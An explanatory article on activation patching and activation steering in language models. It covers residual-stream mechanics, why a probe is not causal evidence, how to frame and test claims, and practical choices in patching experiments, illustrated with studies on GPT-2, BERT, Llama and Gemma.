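# Activation steering and activation patching as causal tests of language model internals, and the computing they need

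## How a language model's internals can be read and changed

Activation patching and activation steering are experimental methods for studying how a language model produces its output. In both, a researcher changes some of the numbers the model computes between input and output, lets the computation finish, and compares the result with an unchanged run. Patching copies numbers from a run on one text into a run on another, while steering adds or subtracts a chosen set of numbers. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computations a trained neural network carries out. Researchers use them to test guesses about those computations, for instance that a model retrieves a landmark's city in its middle layers.

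### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design with a stack of similar layers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses the example prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown". The main model in the paper was GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed afterwards.

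Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Names often take several tokens. "Colosseum" takes four in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). The model looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token and combines it with information about the token's position. The list has 1,600 entries in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in Llama-2-7B, a later model.

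From here on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. Meng and colleagues write the step for one position as

*h*(*l*) = *h*(*l* − 1) + *a*(*l*) + *m*(*l*)

Here *h*(*l*) is the vector after layer *l*, *a*(*l*) is what the layer's attention heads add, and *m*(*l*) is what its MLP block adds. The final vector is therefore the starting vector plus every layer's contribution. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), treats this sum as the basis for decomposing a model's output. A later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite. Steering is a fairly natural thing to try because it adds a vector to the stream, as every layer already does.

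Attention heads move information between positions. At "downtown", a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from each position so far. It turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one and uses them to combine another set of vectors, the values, into what it adds to the stream. Because a head cannot read from later positions, the vector at "downtown" may well hold information about the Space Needle, but the vector at "Needle" cannot hold any about "downtown". An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a learned matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. A component is any part of the model that a researcher can intervene on separately, such as a head, an MLP block or a whole layer.

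After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix, the unembedding matrix. This gives a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and for this prompt "Seattle" should have the highest. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. To write a longer text, the software appends the chosen token to the input and runs the model again.

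An activation is the set of numbers the model computes at one internal point while processing a given input. For example, the 1,600 numbers at the last token of "Space Needle" after layer 15 are an activation. Replacing "Space Needle" with "Eiffel Tower" in the prompt changes the activation but not the weights.

### Reading an activation, replacing it, adding to it

A researcher can read an activation without disturbing it. The usual instrument is a probe, a small classifier that learns from many examples to predict some property from the activation: whether a statement is true, say, or what part of speech a word is. In its simplest, linear form a probe is a weighted sum,

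*ŷ* = *w* · *h* + *b*

where *h* is the activation, *w* and *b* are numbers learned for the probe, and *ŷ* is its prediction. The language model itself stays frozen, so probes are cheap, and researchers commonly use them to shortlist layers and heads for closer study, as the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) notes. The logit lens is a way of reading that needs no training at all. It applies the unembedding matrix to a middle layer, as though the model had to answer at that point. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the layer-20 vector at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower ranks "France" first and "Paris" third.

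An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation during a forward pass. The remaining layers then compute as usual from the changed value. To make the change, the researcher attaches a hook, a short function that runs when the computation reaches a chosen layer and alters the activation there.

In activation patching the new value comes from another run. Lincroft and colleagues take the layer-20 vector at "Tower" and put it into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", at the same layer:

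*h*(Colosseum run) ← *h*(Eiffel Tower run)

The model normally completes the Colosseum prompt with "Rome", but after the patch it answers "Paris". The prompt is the same both times, so the copied vector caused the change.

In activation steering the researcher supplies a vector *v* and adds it at a chosen strength α, the steering coefficient:

*h* ← *h* + α*v*

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues made such a vector by subtracting a model's activations on the word "Hate" from its activations on the word "Love". The model normally continued the prompt "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the vector added, it continued with a declaration of love.

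Steering can also take something out. If *v* has length one, then *v* · *h* measures how far the activation extends in the direction of *v*, and

*h* ← *h* − (*v* · *h*)*v*

removes that part and leaves the rest. A more general version sets the measurement to any chosen value *T* by adding (*T* − *v* · *h*)*v*. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found almost no difference in behaviour between plain addition and this version once the two moved the activation equally far. Setting the value mainly helped to keep the text coherent at extreme strengths.

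### Why a successful probe is not enough

A probe that works shows that the information is present. Whether the model does anything with it is a separate matter, and a toy network from Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, makes the gap easy to see. The network adds three numbers *i*, *j* and *k*. It has three internal values:

- *i* + *j*
- *i* + *j* + *k*
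- *k*

The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the network returns the middle value and ignores the other two.

A researcher might guess that this network adds the way a person might, by computing *i* + *j* and then adding *k*. A probe can read *i* + *j* from the top value with perfect accuracy, but a patch shows that the network doesn't use this partial sum to produce its answer. On the input (1, 2, 3), the top value is 3 and the output is 6. On (4, 5, 6), the top value is 9. If the guess were right, copying that 9 into the run on (1, 2, 3) would change the output to 9 + 3 = 12, but the output stays at 6.

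Trained models show the same gap as this constructed example. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, an early Google transformer, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then looked inside it for the relation between two matching noun phrases. Probes found the relation at nearly every location the researchers examined, but patching showed that only a few of those locations held it in a form that affected the answer.

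In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained probes to detect a grammatical property in BERT, deleted the directions those probes used, and repeated this until no linear probe could detect the property. They then measured how well BERT still predicted words. A probe identified where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, yet deleting that information left word-prediction accuracy unchanged at 94%. Deleting coarse part-of-speech information reduced it from 94% to 62%. Deleting the same number of random directions reduced it only to 90%, so general damage alone does not explain the part-of-speech result.

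Elazar and colleagues deleted the phrase-boundary information just before the word-prediction step, and they suggest that BERT may use it earlier. The phrase result doesn't rule this out, because an intervention only tests whether a model uses information from the point of the intervention onwards.

Studies of newer models have found similar results. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that separates true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google. It used a sparse autoencoder (a second network that splits activations into many simpler features) to find what the probe relied on. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) followed models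 through training and found that information mostly becomes readable before an intervention along the same direction has much effect. This lag did not shrink in larger models.

The direction that best distinguishes two cases in a model's activations is not always the best one for steering. *How Language Models Choose Sides* gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pairs of conflicting instructions, such as to answer in JSON or in plain text. The direction that separated the two cases most cleanly scored only 0.156 on the paper's measure of successful steering, and using it also caused refusals and repetition. A direction averaged from several probes scored 0.530.

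Even when adding a probe's direction does nothing, the model may still use the property. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) therefore studies a case where the model is already known to use the property. Earlier research had found a direction for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B that does change the model's answers, so if a probe trained on birth years fails to steer the model, the problem must be the probe.

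Reading a model's internals is quick and narrows the search. But a model can represent X without using it, so supporting the claim that it uses X requires an intervention chosen to fit that claim.

### Where the methods came from

Patching grew out of causal mediation analysis, a method for working out how a cause produces its effect. In the standard example, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a drug for a disease gives patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches also affects the disease. The analysis separates the drug's direct effect on the disease from its indirect effect through the aspirin.

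In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated neurons and attention heads as mediators, the intermediate steps through which a change in the prompt affects the output. In one example, the model continued "The nurse said that" with "she" 22.4% of the time and "he" 3.1%. With "man" in place of "nurse", the figures were 2.4% and 31.5%. To measure how much of that difference passed through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it had taken with "man". This is activation patching under another name. Much of the effect passed through relatively few components. Vig and colleagues also point out that a researcher can run the same sentence through a model under any intervention, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

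The interchange interventions of Geiger and colleagues use the same operation but add a stricter test. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm that the network might be following, makes the same swap in both, and checks that their outputs agree, as in the example of the sum that should have come to 12. BERT passed this test only on a subset of the inputs. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the approach into a general theory that also covers variables spread across several components.

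Meng and colleagues used patching to study factual recall and called the method causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL on a prompt like the one about the Space Needle, ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for the subject's name, and then restored one internal vector at a time to its value from the first run. Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector, at the last token of the name after layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. MLP blocks had much more influence at that position than attention did. Based on these results, they proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers store facts about a subject and that attention later copies the fact to the end of the prompt. The proposal goes somewhat beyond the measurement, which locates an influence on the answer but does not establish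 how the weights store the fact.

Steering has different origins. Image researchers had long known that moving a generative model's internal vector in a certain direction could put a smile on a face. In text, Dathathri and colleagues used a separate classifier in 2020 to push a language model's activations towards a wanted attribute, and Subramani and colleagues searched for steering vectors by optimisation in 2022. Turner and colleagues made steering vectors without optimisation, by subtracting the activations for one short prompt from those for another, and called the method activation addition.

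Early researchers on activation steering wanted to control a model's output. They measured whether steering made the text less toxic or more positive, and whether the text stayed fluent. These are sensible tests of a control method, but they do not show how the unsteered model arrives at its tone. They were not designed to support the use of steering as evidence about how a model works.

### Why the model's weights have to be available

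Patching and steering require software that can stop the forward pass at a chosen layer, copy out a vector and write another one in. A chat window doesn't allow this because it only takes in a prompt and returns finished text. Researchers need the model's weights to run these experiments. A company that keeps its weights private can run them on its own models, but outside researchers cannot unless the company gives them access.

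Outside researchers work on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so the same few families (GPT-2, BERT, OPT, Llama, Gemma) appear throughout the literature. A result from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is evidence about that model, and outsiders can't test whether it holds for a closed commercial system unless the owner gives them access.

Researchers can run interventions on a model without having its weights on their own machine. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared service, hosts open-weight models and runs interventions that users send to it. PatchLens, the browser tool that Lincroft and colleagues built for people without machine learning training, works this way. The host still has to do the computing, which can be substantial because a full patching sweep needs a separate forward pass for every component it tests.

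## Stating the claim and choosing the intervention that could refute it

When Lincroft and colleagues copied one vector from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum prompt, the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". A researcher might conclude that the vector affects the answer, that it is enough to produce "Paris", or that it carries the landmark's city. The experiment doesn't establish the last claim, because a vector that held only the landmark's identity, leaving later layers to look up the city, would have had the same effect. Repeating the experiment with a question about the year of construction would help distinguish these two explanations, because a vector that carried only the city should not change the date the model gives for the Colosseum.

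It is safer to write down the claim, and the result that would count against it, before seeing any results. Researchers who choose their wording afterwards can usually find a strong claim that fits what they found.

### Six claims and their tests

The table lists claims roughly from weak to strong. Ablating a component means removing its contribution by setting it to zero, to an average or to its value on another input. A clean prompt produces the behaviour under study, and a corrupted prompt closely matches the clean one but does not produce that behaviour.

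| Claim | Test | Prediction to write down | Result that counts against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The information is present | Train a probe and score it on new items | Accuracy well above that of a probe trained on shuffled labels | Accuracy no better than with shuffled labels |
| The component matters | Patch or ablate it | The output moves further than it does for control components | The output moves no further than it does for controls |
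| The component is necessary | Ablate it and leave the rest alone | The behaviour falls below a stated level | The behaviour survives |
| The component is sufficient | Copy its clean activation into a corrupted run | The behaviour returns to a stated level | The behaviour stays below that level |
| The activation carries variable X | Swap it between inputs that differ in X, and between inputs that differ only in other ways | The answer follows the new value of X, and the other swaps leave it alone | The answer changes to something else, or changes when X is the same |
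| Later layers use X by a known rule | Write in values of X that the prompt does not contain | The exact answer the rule gives for each value | Answers that depart from the rule |

Only the first claim can be tested without an intervention, and the test still needs controls. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) trained probes on pairs of questions, one asking whether A causes B and the other whether B causes A. Both questions in a pair went into either the training set or the test set, so a probe could not do well on a test question by having trained on the other question in its pair. The researchers also trained probes on shuffled labels to measure the accuracy a probe reaches when the labels are unrelated to the questions. If a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot read.

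The last two claims specify a variable, so the prediction has to be a particular answer, like the 12 that the toy adding network failed to give. A prediction that the output would only change in some way could come true even if the claim were false.

### What "necessary" and "sufficient" mean

A component can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary for it, and the reverse is also possible. For example, if two attention heads can each supply the same name, each is sufficient but neither is necessary.

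Researchers also use "sufficient" in more than one sense. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) applies the word to circuits, which are sets of components that researchers claim carry out a behaviour. It calls a circuit necessary if ablating it removes the behaviour, and sufficient if the circuit alone retains it. The patching test in the table is easier to pass because the rest of the model keeps working. The Eiffel Tower vector was sufficient in this easier sense, since all the later layers were still there to turn it into "Paris". *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), which studies how models make verbs agree with their subjects, gives a practical reason to avoid the stricter test for single components: "everything else" is hard to define when the candidate is one head.

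Removing a circuit rarely eliminates a behaviour completely, so an all-or-nothing test of necessity is often too strict. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) proposes a test of "partial necessity", which checks whether removing the candidate circuit does significantly more damage than removing randomly drawn circuits. For sufficiency, the candidate has to preserve the model's behaviour better than a stated fraction of random circuits. How hard both tests are to pass depends on how the researcher draws the random circuits, so the plan should specify that method too.

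If a behaviour survives the ablation of a component, that is evidence against the component being necessary, but it may still have been involved. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) calls this overdetermination. When several similar causes are present at once, removing one changes nothing, so the experiment misses that cause. A null result from ablation alone is therefore weak evidence against the claim that the component matters. Copying the component's clean activation into a corrupted run is a second test, which may show an effect that ablation missed.

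### Which evidence supports which claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers often claim more than their methods can support. They sort claims using a three-rung ladder from Judea Pearl, with a model's refusals as the example:

- Association. If activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, a researcher may say that refusal is readable there.
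- Intervention. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may say so for the conditions tested, but may not call them *the* refusal mechanism.
- Counterfactual. Given one prompt on which the model complied with a harmful request, the question is what change to its activations would have made it refuse.

Joshi and colleagues argue that evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. A patching result shows that changing a set of components *S* shifts the output on average over some prompts. Anyone who calls *S* "the mechanism" is also claiming that the model needs *S* and that no other set would do. Similarly, a steering vector that controls politeness may mix several concepts or work through computations the model does not normally use. Joshi and colleagues place necessity on the top rung because it concerns what the model would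 have done on this very prompt without *S*. They describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

That last step seems too strong for language models, which researchers can rerun on the same prompt. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out that a network has no randomness inside it: a fixed input and a fixed intervention always give the same output. Joshi and colleagues write necessity as

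*y*(*x*₀, with *S* set to 0) ≠ *y*(*x*₀)

and a researcher can check this with two forward passes on the prompt *x*₀. Comparing raw scores, before the software samples any text, keeps chance out of it. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) goes further and argues that the three rungs take the same mathematical form in language models, though they keep different meanings. Its result covers questions that condition only on the root variable of the causal model, so Asiaee's simpler point bears more directly on patching.

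The warning about overclaiming still holds, for a different reason. Two forward passes show only what happens on one prompt when one component is set to zero. Replacing the component's activation with an average, or with its value from another prompt, may give a different result, and so may testing a different prompt. No number of successful ablations of *S* can show that *S* is the only set of components that could do the job. Joshi and colleagues treat uniqueness as a separate requirement and recommend patching in both directions between clean and corrupted runs as a practical step.

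Joshi and colleagues compared wording with method in 186 claims from 50 papers and found that 53.5% were worded more strongly than the method supports. This estimate is uncertain, because a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the initial sorting under human oversight, and the results varied when seven models repeated it from identical instructions. Their figures ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%, and Opus gave 41.9%. In the instructions, "encodes" counted as a word for the strongest kind of claim and hedges such as "may" were ignored, but in the checklist at the end of the same paper, "encodes" counts as a claim of association. Joshi and colleagues say that the study measures how readers might take the wording and does not show that the findings are unreliable. They also report that deleting part-of-speech information hardly affected BERT, whereas Elazar and colleagues found a large drop in word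 prediction when they deleted coarse part-of-speech categories.

Their checklist is useful even without the ladder. Researchers who follow it state the exact quantity they measured, the alternatives they did not rule out, what they varied to test robustness, and how far the claim extends, for example only to GPT-2 Small and English subject–verb agreement.

### A readable direction that did not steer

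Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied the realization effect, a finding from behavioural economics. People tend to take more risk after a loss that is still open, such as a fall in shares they still hold, and less after a loss they have settled. The study looked at behaviour first, then used probe-like reading, and then steering.

The researchers first used prompts alone. They gave 25 models short scenarios and asked for a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk preference from 1 to 5, which produced 53,547 usable wagers. The framing changed the models' answers, but not in the same pattern as in people. For instance, larger settled losses raised the models' wagers, whereas they lower people's wagers.

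The internal experiments used Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, and 756 matched pairs of prompts, each with one settled and one open version. Subtracting the average layer-18 activation for the open versions from the average for the settled ones gave a direction. On 756 new pairs, the settled prompt lay further along this direction 91.1% of the time, falling to 80.6% for the 324 pairs that asked for a wager or an investment choice. In a small set of new prompts written by DeepSeek, another language model, the figure was 92.9% for 28 general pairs and 75% for 12 pairs about choices. Whether a prompt was settled or open could therefore be read from the activations, though less clearly in the prompts where this information was supposed to affect behaviour.

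The direction also seemed to predict behaviour, but this relationship mostly disappeared when Walsh and Barkett controlled for prompt features such as subject and amount of money. Prompts one standard deviation further along the direction had wagers 84 francs higher before the controls and 5 francs higher after them, and the smaller difference was not statistically significant. Within matched pairs, the correlation between the change in the activation and the change in the wager was only 0.07.

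They then added the direction at the last token, at five strengths, on the 648 prompts from the 324 pairs. Each row compares steered answers with unsteered answers to the same prompts:

| Steering scale | Mean change in wager (francs) | Mean change in risk score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −50 (towards open) | +11.80 | +0.094 |
| +50 (towards settled) | +7.24 | +0.013 |
| +75 | +8.21 | −0.025 |
| +100 | +15.24 | −0.050 |
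| +150 | +12.80 | −0.080 |

The median change was zero for both measures at every strength. If the direction controlled risk-taking, steering with opposite signs should have moved the answers in opposite directions, but average wagers rose slightly with both signs. Walsh and Barkett conclude that a model can be sensitive to framing and have a readable representation without that representation causally controlling its answers.

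The data support these claims for wagers, and for this direction at this layer and token. They do not show that Gemma's output is unaffected by whether a loss is settled. Showing that would have required a positive control, a task on which steering clearly works. Walsh and Barkett tried one by asking the model to label each scenario as settled or open. Steering at +100 raised the share of "settled" labels from 14.0% to 19.8%, and steering at −100 lowered it to 12.0%. But the unsteered model labeled only 52% of scenarios correctly, some prompts contained the instruction twice, and the direction for this test came from all the pairs, not just the training pairs. The null result on wagers could therefore mean that the model doesn't use the direction, or that the intervention was too weak or in the wrong place.

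Walsh and Barkett argue that the intervention was not too weak, because even a weak intervention's effect would reverse at the negative scale. But a weak enough intervention would have no measurable effect at either sign. The risk scores also fall steadily across the table, from +0.094 to −0.080. That shift is small on a five-point scale and, without confidence intervals, may be noise, but it does not prove that the intervention had no effect. About a quarter of the prompts at each strength had no usable comparison, partly because the model did not always return the two numbers.

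### Decisions to make before the first run

The first step is to define the quantity being measured. Asiaee recommends defining it as an average over a named set of inputs and a named set of interventions, since changing either can change the answer. In one experiment, he compared a small image classifier with a simplified version that kept half the units in one layer. When each unit's value had a 10% chance of being replaced by its value from another image, the two networks agreed 99.0% of the time. At a 50% chance, they agreed 68.9% of the time. The claim that the simplified network is faithful is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies how often values are replaced.

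A hypothesis cannot be tested on the same data that suggested it. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) fitted both the steering direction and its strength on one half of a dataset and measured the effect on the other half. The same rule applies to choosing a layer, because the layer that scores best out of thirty on one set of prompts does so partly by chance. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) used separate calibration data to choose its task, layer and strength. It notes that these were selected for a strong effect, so the results bear on how steering works when it is effective, but cannot show how often it succeeds.

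Testing on held-out data can greatly shrink the difference between two groups of features without reversing it. *Decodability is Not Causality* reported flip rates of up to 27% for features that the model shared with the probe and 6% for probe-only features. When the researchers ranked features on half the data and tested them on the rest, the rates were 12.2% and 8.5%, with 1.0% for random features.

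A control should also match the real intervention in strength. In that study, the random sets contained as many features as the real one, but removing them barely changed the model's next-word probabilities. Most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any one input, so removing a few at random often has little effect. A stricter control would remove random features that are active, or random directions of the same length. For patching, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends copying in unrelated activations and repeating the test on new families of prompts.

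*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studies sign errors that models make when computing determinants and integrals. Its plan was hard to revise afterwards because, for each model, the researchers committed a short document to git, a system that records every version of a file, before computing any held-out result. The document fixed the data split, the layers, the recipe for the steering direction, and six predictions, each with a numeric pass mark.

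A sweep over many components needs a correction for luck. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so if none of them mattered, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would still flag about seven. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Its cost is easy to work out in advance. For a score between 0 and 1, Asiaee gives the number of prompts as

*n* ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

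where ε is the acceptable error in the average, δ is the chance of missing by more than that, and log is the natural logarithm. With both at 0.05, one head needs 738 prompts. Testing all 144 heads with the correction replaces δ with 0.05/144 and raises the number to 1,732 prompts per head.

The formula is valid only if the researcher fixes *n* in advance. Someone who checks the results every hundred prompts and stops when they look good will report success too often. Asiaee's alternative is a confidence sequence, a running interval that stays valid however often the researcher checks it. The simplest kind is wide, but a version that adapts to the variation in the data can need far fewer prompts. To confirm that a set of 13 heads in GPT-2 Small restored at least 90% of a behaviour, the simple version needed 1,875 prompts and the adaptive one needed 102.

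## Running an activation patching experiment

After writing down the claim and its prediction, the researcher builds matched pairs of prompts and checks that the model does the task. They then save the activations from one run and copy them into another run one site at a time, measuring the output each time. Finally, they average the effects over pairs and plot them by layer and position. Most of these steps involve a choice that can change which components look important.

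Much of the evidence about those choices comes from one task on GPT-2 Small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. It can be solved by outputting the name that has appeared only once.

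Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Duplicate token heads detect, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where they stop the name mover heads from attending to "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" instead and copy it to the output, while two negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to. Because researchers know this circuit in some detail, they can use it to check whether a version of patching finds the right heads. The check is not fully independent, since Wang and colleagues found the circuit with a related method.

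### Building the prompt pairs

The two prompts should differ only in what the researcher wants to trace. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find components that deal with who the person is, but not components that represent the fact that the answer should be a country, because those do the same thing in both runs.

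The indirect object task allows several corruptions, and each one traces something different. The table adapts examples from Heimersheim and Nanda to the sentence about the store:

| Names in the corrupted prompt | Right answer | What patching can trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mary and John … Mary | John | Which name is the indirect object, and where it stands |
| John and Mary … Mary | John | Which name is the indirect object, with its position unchanged |
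| Alice and Bob … Bob | Alice | Where the model represents the names themselves |
| Mary and John … Alice | None | Whether a name occurs twice |
| Alice and Bob … Carol | None | Anything that contributes to the task |

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest small changes to the prompt for a first exploration, because these narrow down what each component responds to. They recommend confirming a finished hypothesis with a wide set of prompts that varies everything the hypothesis mentions.

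Both prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one run corresponds to the same position in the other. Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with names, places and objects that take one token each. The requirement is harder to meet outside simple sentences. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) studied what models do when a comment or function name contradicts the code beneath it. The researchers wrote 45 sets of short Python functions with one or two small changes each, such as "odd" for "even", and made sure each change took the same number of tokens in all four of their models.

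*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score text, handles texts of unequal length by copying only as many positions as the shorter text has. This keeps the code running, but positions after an extra or missing token no longer correspond.

The choice of which word to corrupt strongly affects which heads patching detects, and using only one corruption can miss a good part of the circuit. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched clean head outputs into corrupted runs on 500 of these sentences. They counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the average over all heads. When they changed the second "John" to "Mary" and measured logit difference, they detected seven heads. All seven belong to the known circuit, but they included only one of the three name movers. When they instead replaced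 the first two names with unrelated ones and left the last name unchanged, they detected all three name movers and both negative name movers, but none of the S-inhibition heads.

### Swapped words or random noise

A researcher can also corrupt the original prompt by adding Gaussian noise to the token embeddings of the subject's name, as in causal tracing. The noise usually has a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. This method doesn't require a second prompt, which is convenient when no comparable word has the same number of tokens.

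Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt, adding noise and swapping words, on 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about a temple in Kyoto. In GPT-2 XL, they restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the last token of the subject. With noise, the effect of restoring the layers peaked clearly around layer 16, as in the work of Meng and colleagues, but the peak was hardly visible with swapped words. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped words.

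Noise does not always exaggerate results, though. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, swapping numbers gave results up to four times as sharp as adding noise did on addition and subtraction, and the two methods nearly agreed on multiplication. Zhang and Nanda do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory.

They prefer swapped words because noise gives the model an input unlike anything in its training and may disrupt the mechanism under study. On clean sentences, the name movers put an average attention weight of 0.58 on the indirect object. After a swap, they attended just as strongly to the other name, because the corrupted prompt is itself a normal sentence. Under noise, they split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then brought back only 49% of the logit difference, compared with 104% under swapping. Noise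 also made one early head, 0.10 (layer 0, head 10), look harmful, although Wang and colleagues found evidence that it helps.

The results on a second task are less one-sided than the paper suggests. GPT-2 Small had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17" with a later year. Zhang and Nanda say the two methods found mostly different heads, but when logit difference is the measure, three of the five helpful heads appear in both lists. The larger problem with noise is that it flagged three heads as harmful, while swapping flagged none.

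Heimersheim and Nanda add that the method is sensitive to the noise level. With slightly less noise than usual, the model can still answer correctly, which leaves nothing for patching to restore. It seems best to swap words where possible and use noise only for prompts that have no matching alternative.

### Checking that the model does the task

A patching experiment explains a difference between two runs, so it needs runs in which the model behaves differently. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on 100,000 sentences and found that it gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. On average, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher and its probability was 49%.

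Ranking "Mary" above "John" is an easier test than ranking it above every other word, so a report should state which test the model passed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 Small on the paper's own set of these sentences, so about one prompt in five had no correct behaviour to trace.

One solution is to filter the prompts. For their arithmetic experiments, Zhang and Nanda drew 200 prompts and discarded those on which GPT-J's top answer was wrong. Filtering makes the plots cleaner, but it restricts the claim to prompts that the model gets right, and the report should give the number discarded. The corrupted prompts need the same check, because the corruption has failed if the model still favours "Mary" after the swap.

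### Saving activations and patching them in

The researcher runs the first prompt and saves the activations at every site to be tested, then runs the second prompt with a hook that overwrites the activation at one site with its saved value. Libraries such as TransformerLens provide the hooks. Zhang and Nanda used TransformerLens, as did Abdelsalam and colleagues later.

Two quick checks catch most programming errors. Overwriting a run's activations with its own values should leave its output unchanged. Overwriting the residual stream at every position after one layer with the other run's values should reproduce that run's output, because the later layers have no other input.

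Suppose that the clean prompt is the sentence about the store and that the corrupted prompt repeats "Mary" in place of the second "John". The measure throughout is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". The numbers here are invented:

| Run | Logit difference |
| --- | --- |
| Clean | 3.5 |
| Corrupted | −3.5 |
| Corrupted, with one head's clean output (denoising) | 0.7 |
| Clean, with the same head's corrupted output (noising) | 2.8 |

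The clean and corrupted runs are 7 points apart. Denoising moves the corrupted run up by 4.2 points, so it recovers

(0.7 − (−3.5)) / (3.5 − (−3.5)) = 4.2 / 7 = 60%

of the difference. Noising moves the clean run down by 0.7 points, which is a loss of 10%. This head's clean output does a lot to restore the preference for "Mary", yet the clean run manages nearly as well without it. One possible reason is that other heads supply the same information.

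Denoising tests whether an activation is enough to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that either can miss components the other finds. If the patched output is unchanged, the activation may still hold relevant information that has no effect until a second component is restored as well, so Lincroft and colleagues are too quick to conclude that the information was encoded elsewhere. Running both directions doubles the work but is usually worth it. Abdelsalam and colleagues included both directions in their design.

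### Choosing what to measure

Zhang and Nanda prefer logit difference as the measure, as do Heimersheim and Nanda. Each component's addition to the residual stream raises or lowers the logit difference by a roughly fixed amount, apart from the rescaling before the final step. A component that raises the scores of all names equally also leaves the logit difference unchanged, so it isn't mistaken for one that helps with the task.

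The logit difference can rise for the wrong reason. In the invented example, a patch that damaged the model and left both names with equal scores would give a logit difference of 0, which counts as 50% recovered, not far below the 60% for the head. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend looking at the scores for the right and wrong answers separately. If the score for "John" has collapsed and the score for "Mary" has not risen, the patch has probably damaged the model.

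Probability is easier to explain but distorts the size of effects. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. If "Mary" and "John" were the only two possible words, using probability would change the invented results from 60% recovered and 10% lost to 68% recovered and 3% lost.

Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. In Zhang and Nanda's swapped prompts, the right name had a probability of only 0.03 before patching, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Patching head 11.10, one of the two negative name movers, lowered it by 0.022, which was below the detection threshold. Logit difference detected both heads. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability was 0.0005 and probability detected neither head.

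The choice of measure also matters for claims about factual recall. Using swapped prompts in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that effects at the last token of the subject were 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise instead of swapped prompts, the ratio was 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference, so by the second measure the middle tokens had larger effects. The special role that Meng and colleagues proposed for the last subject token is therefore clearer with probability than with logit difference.

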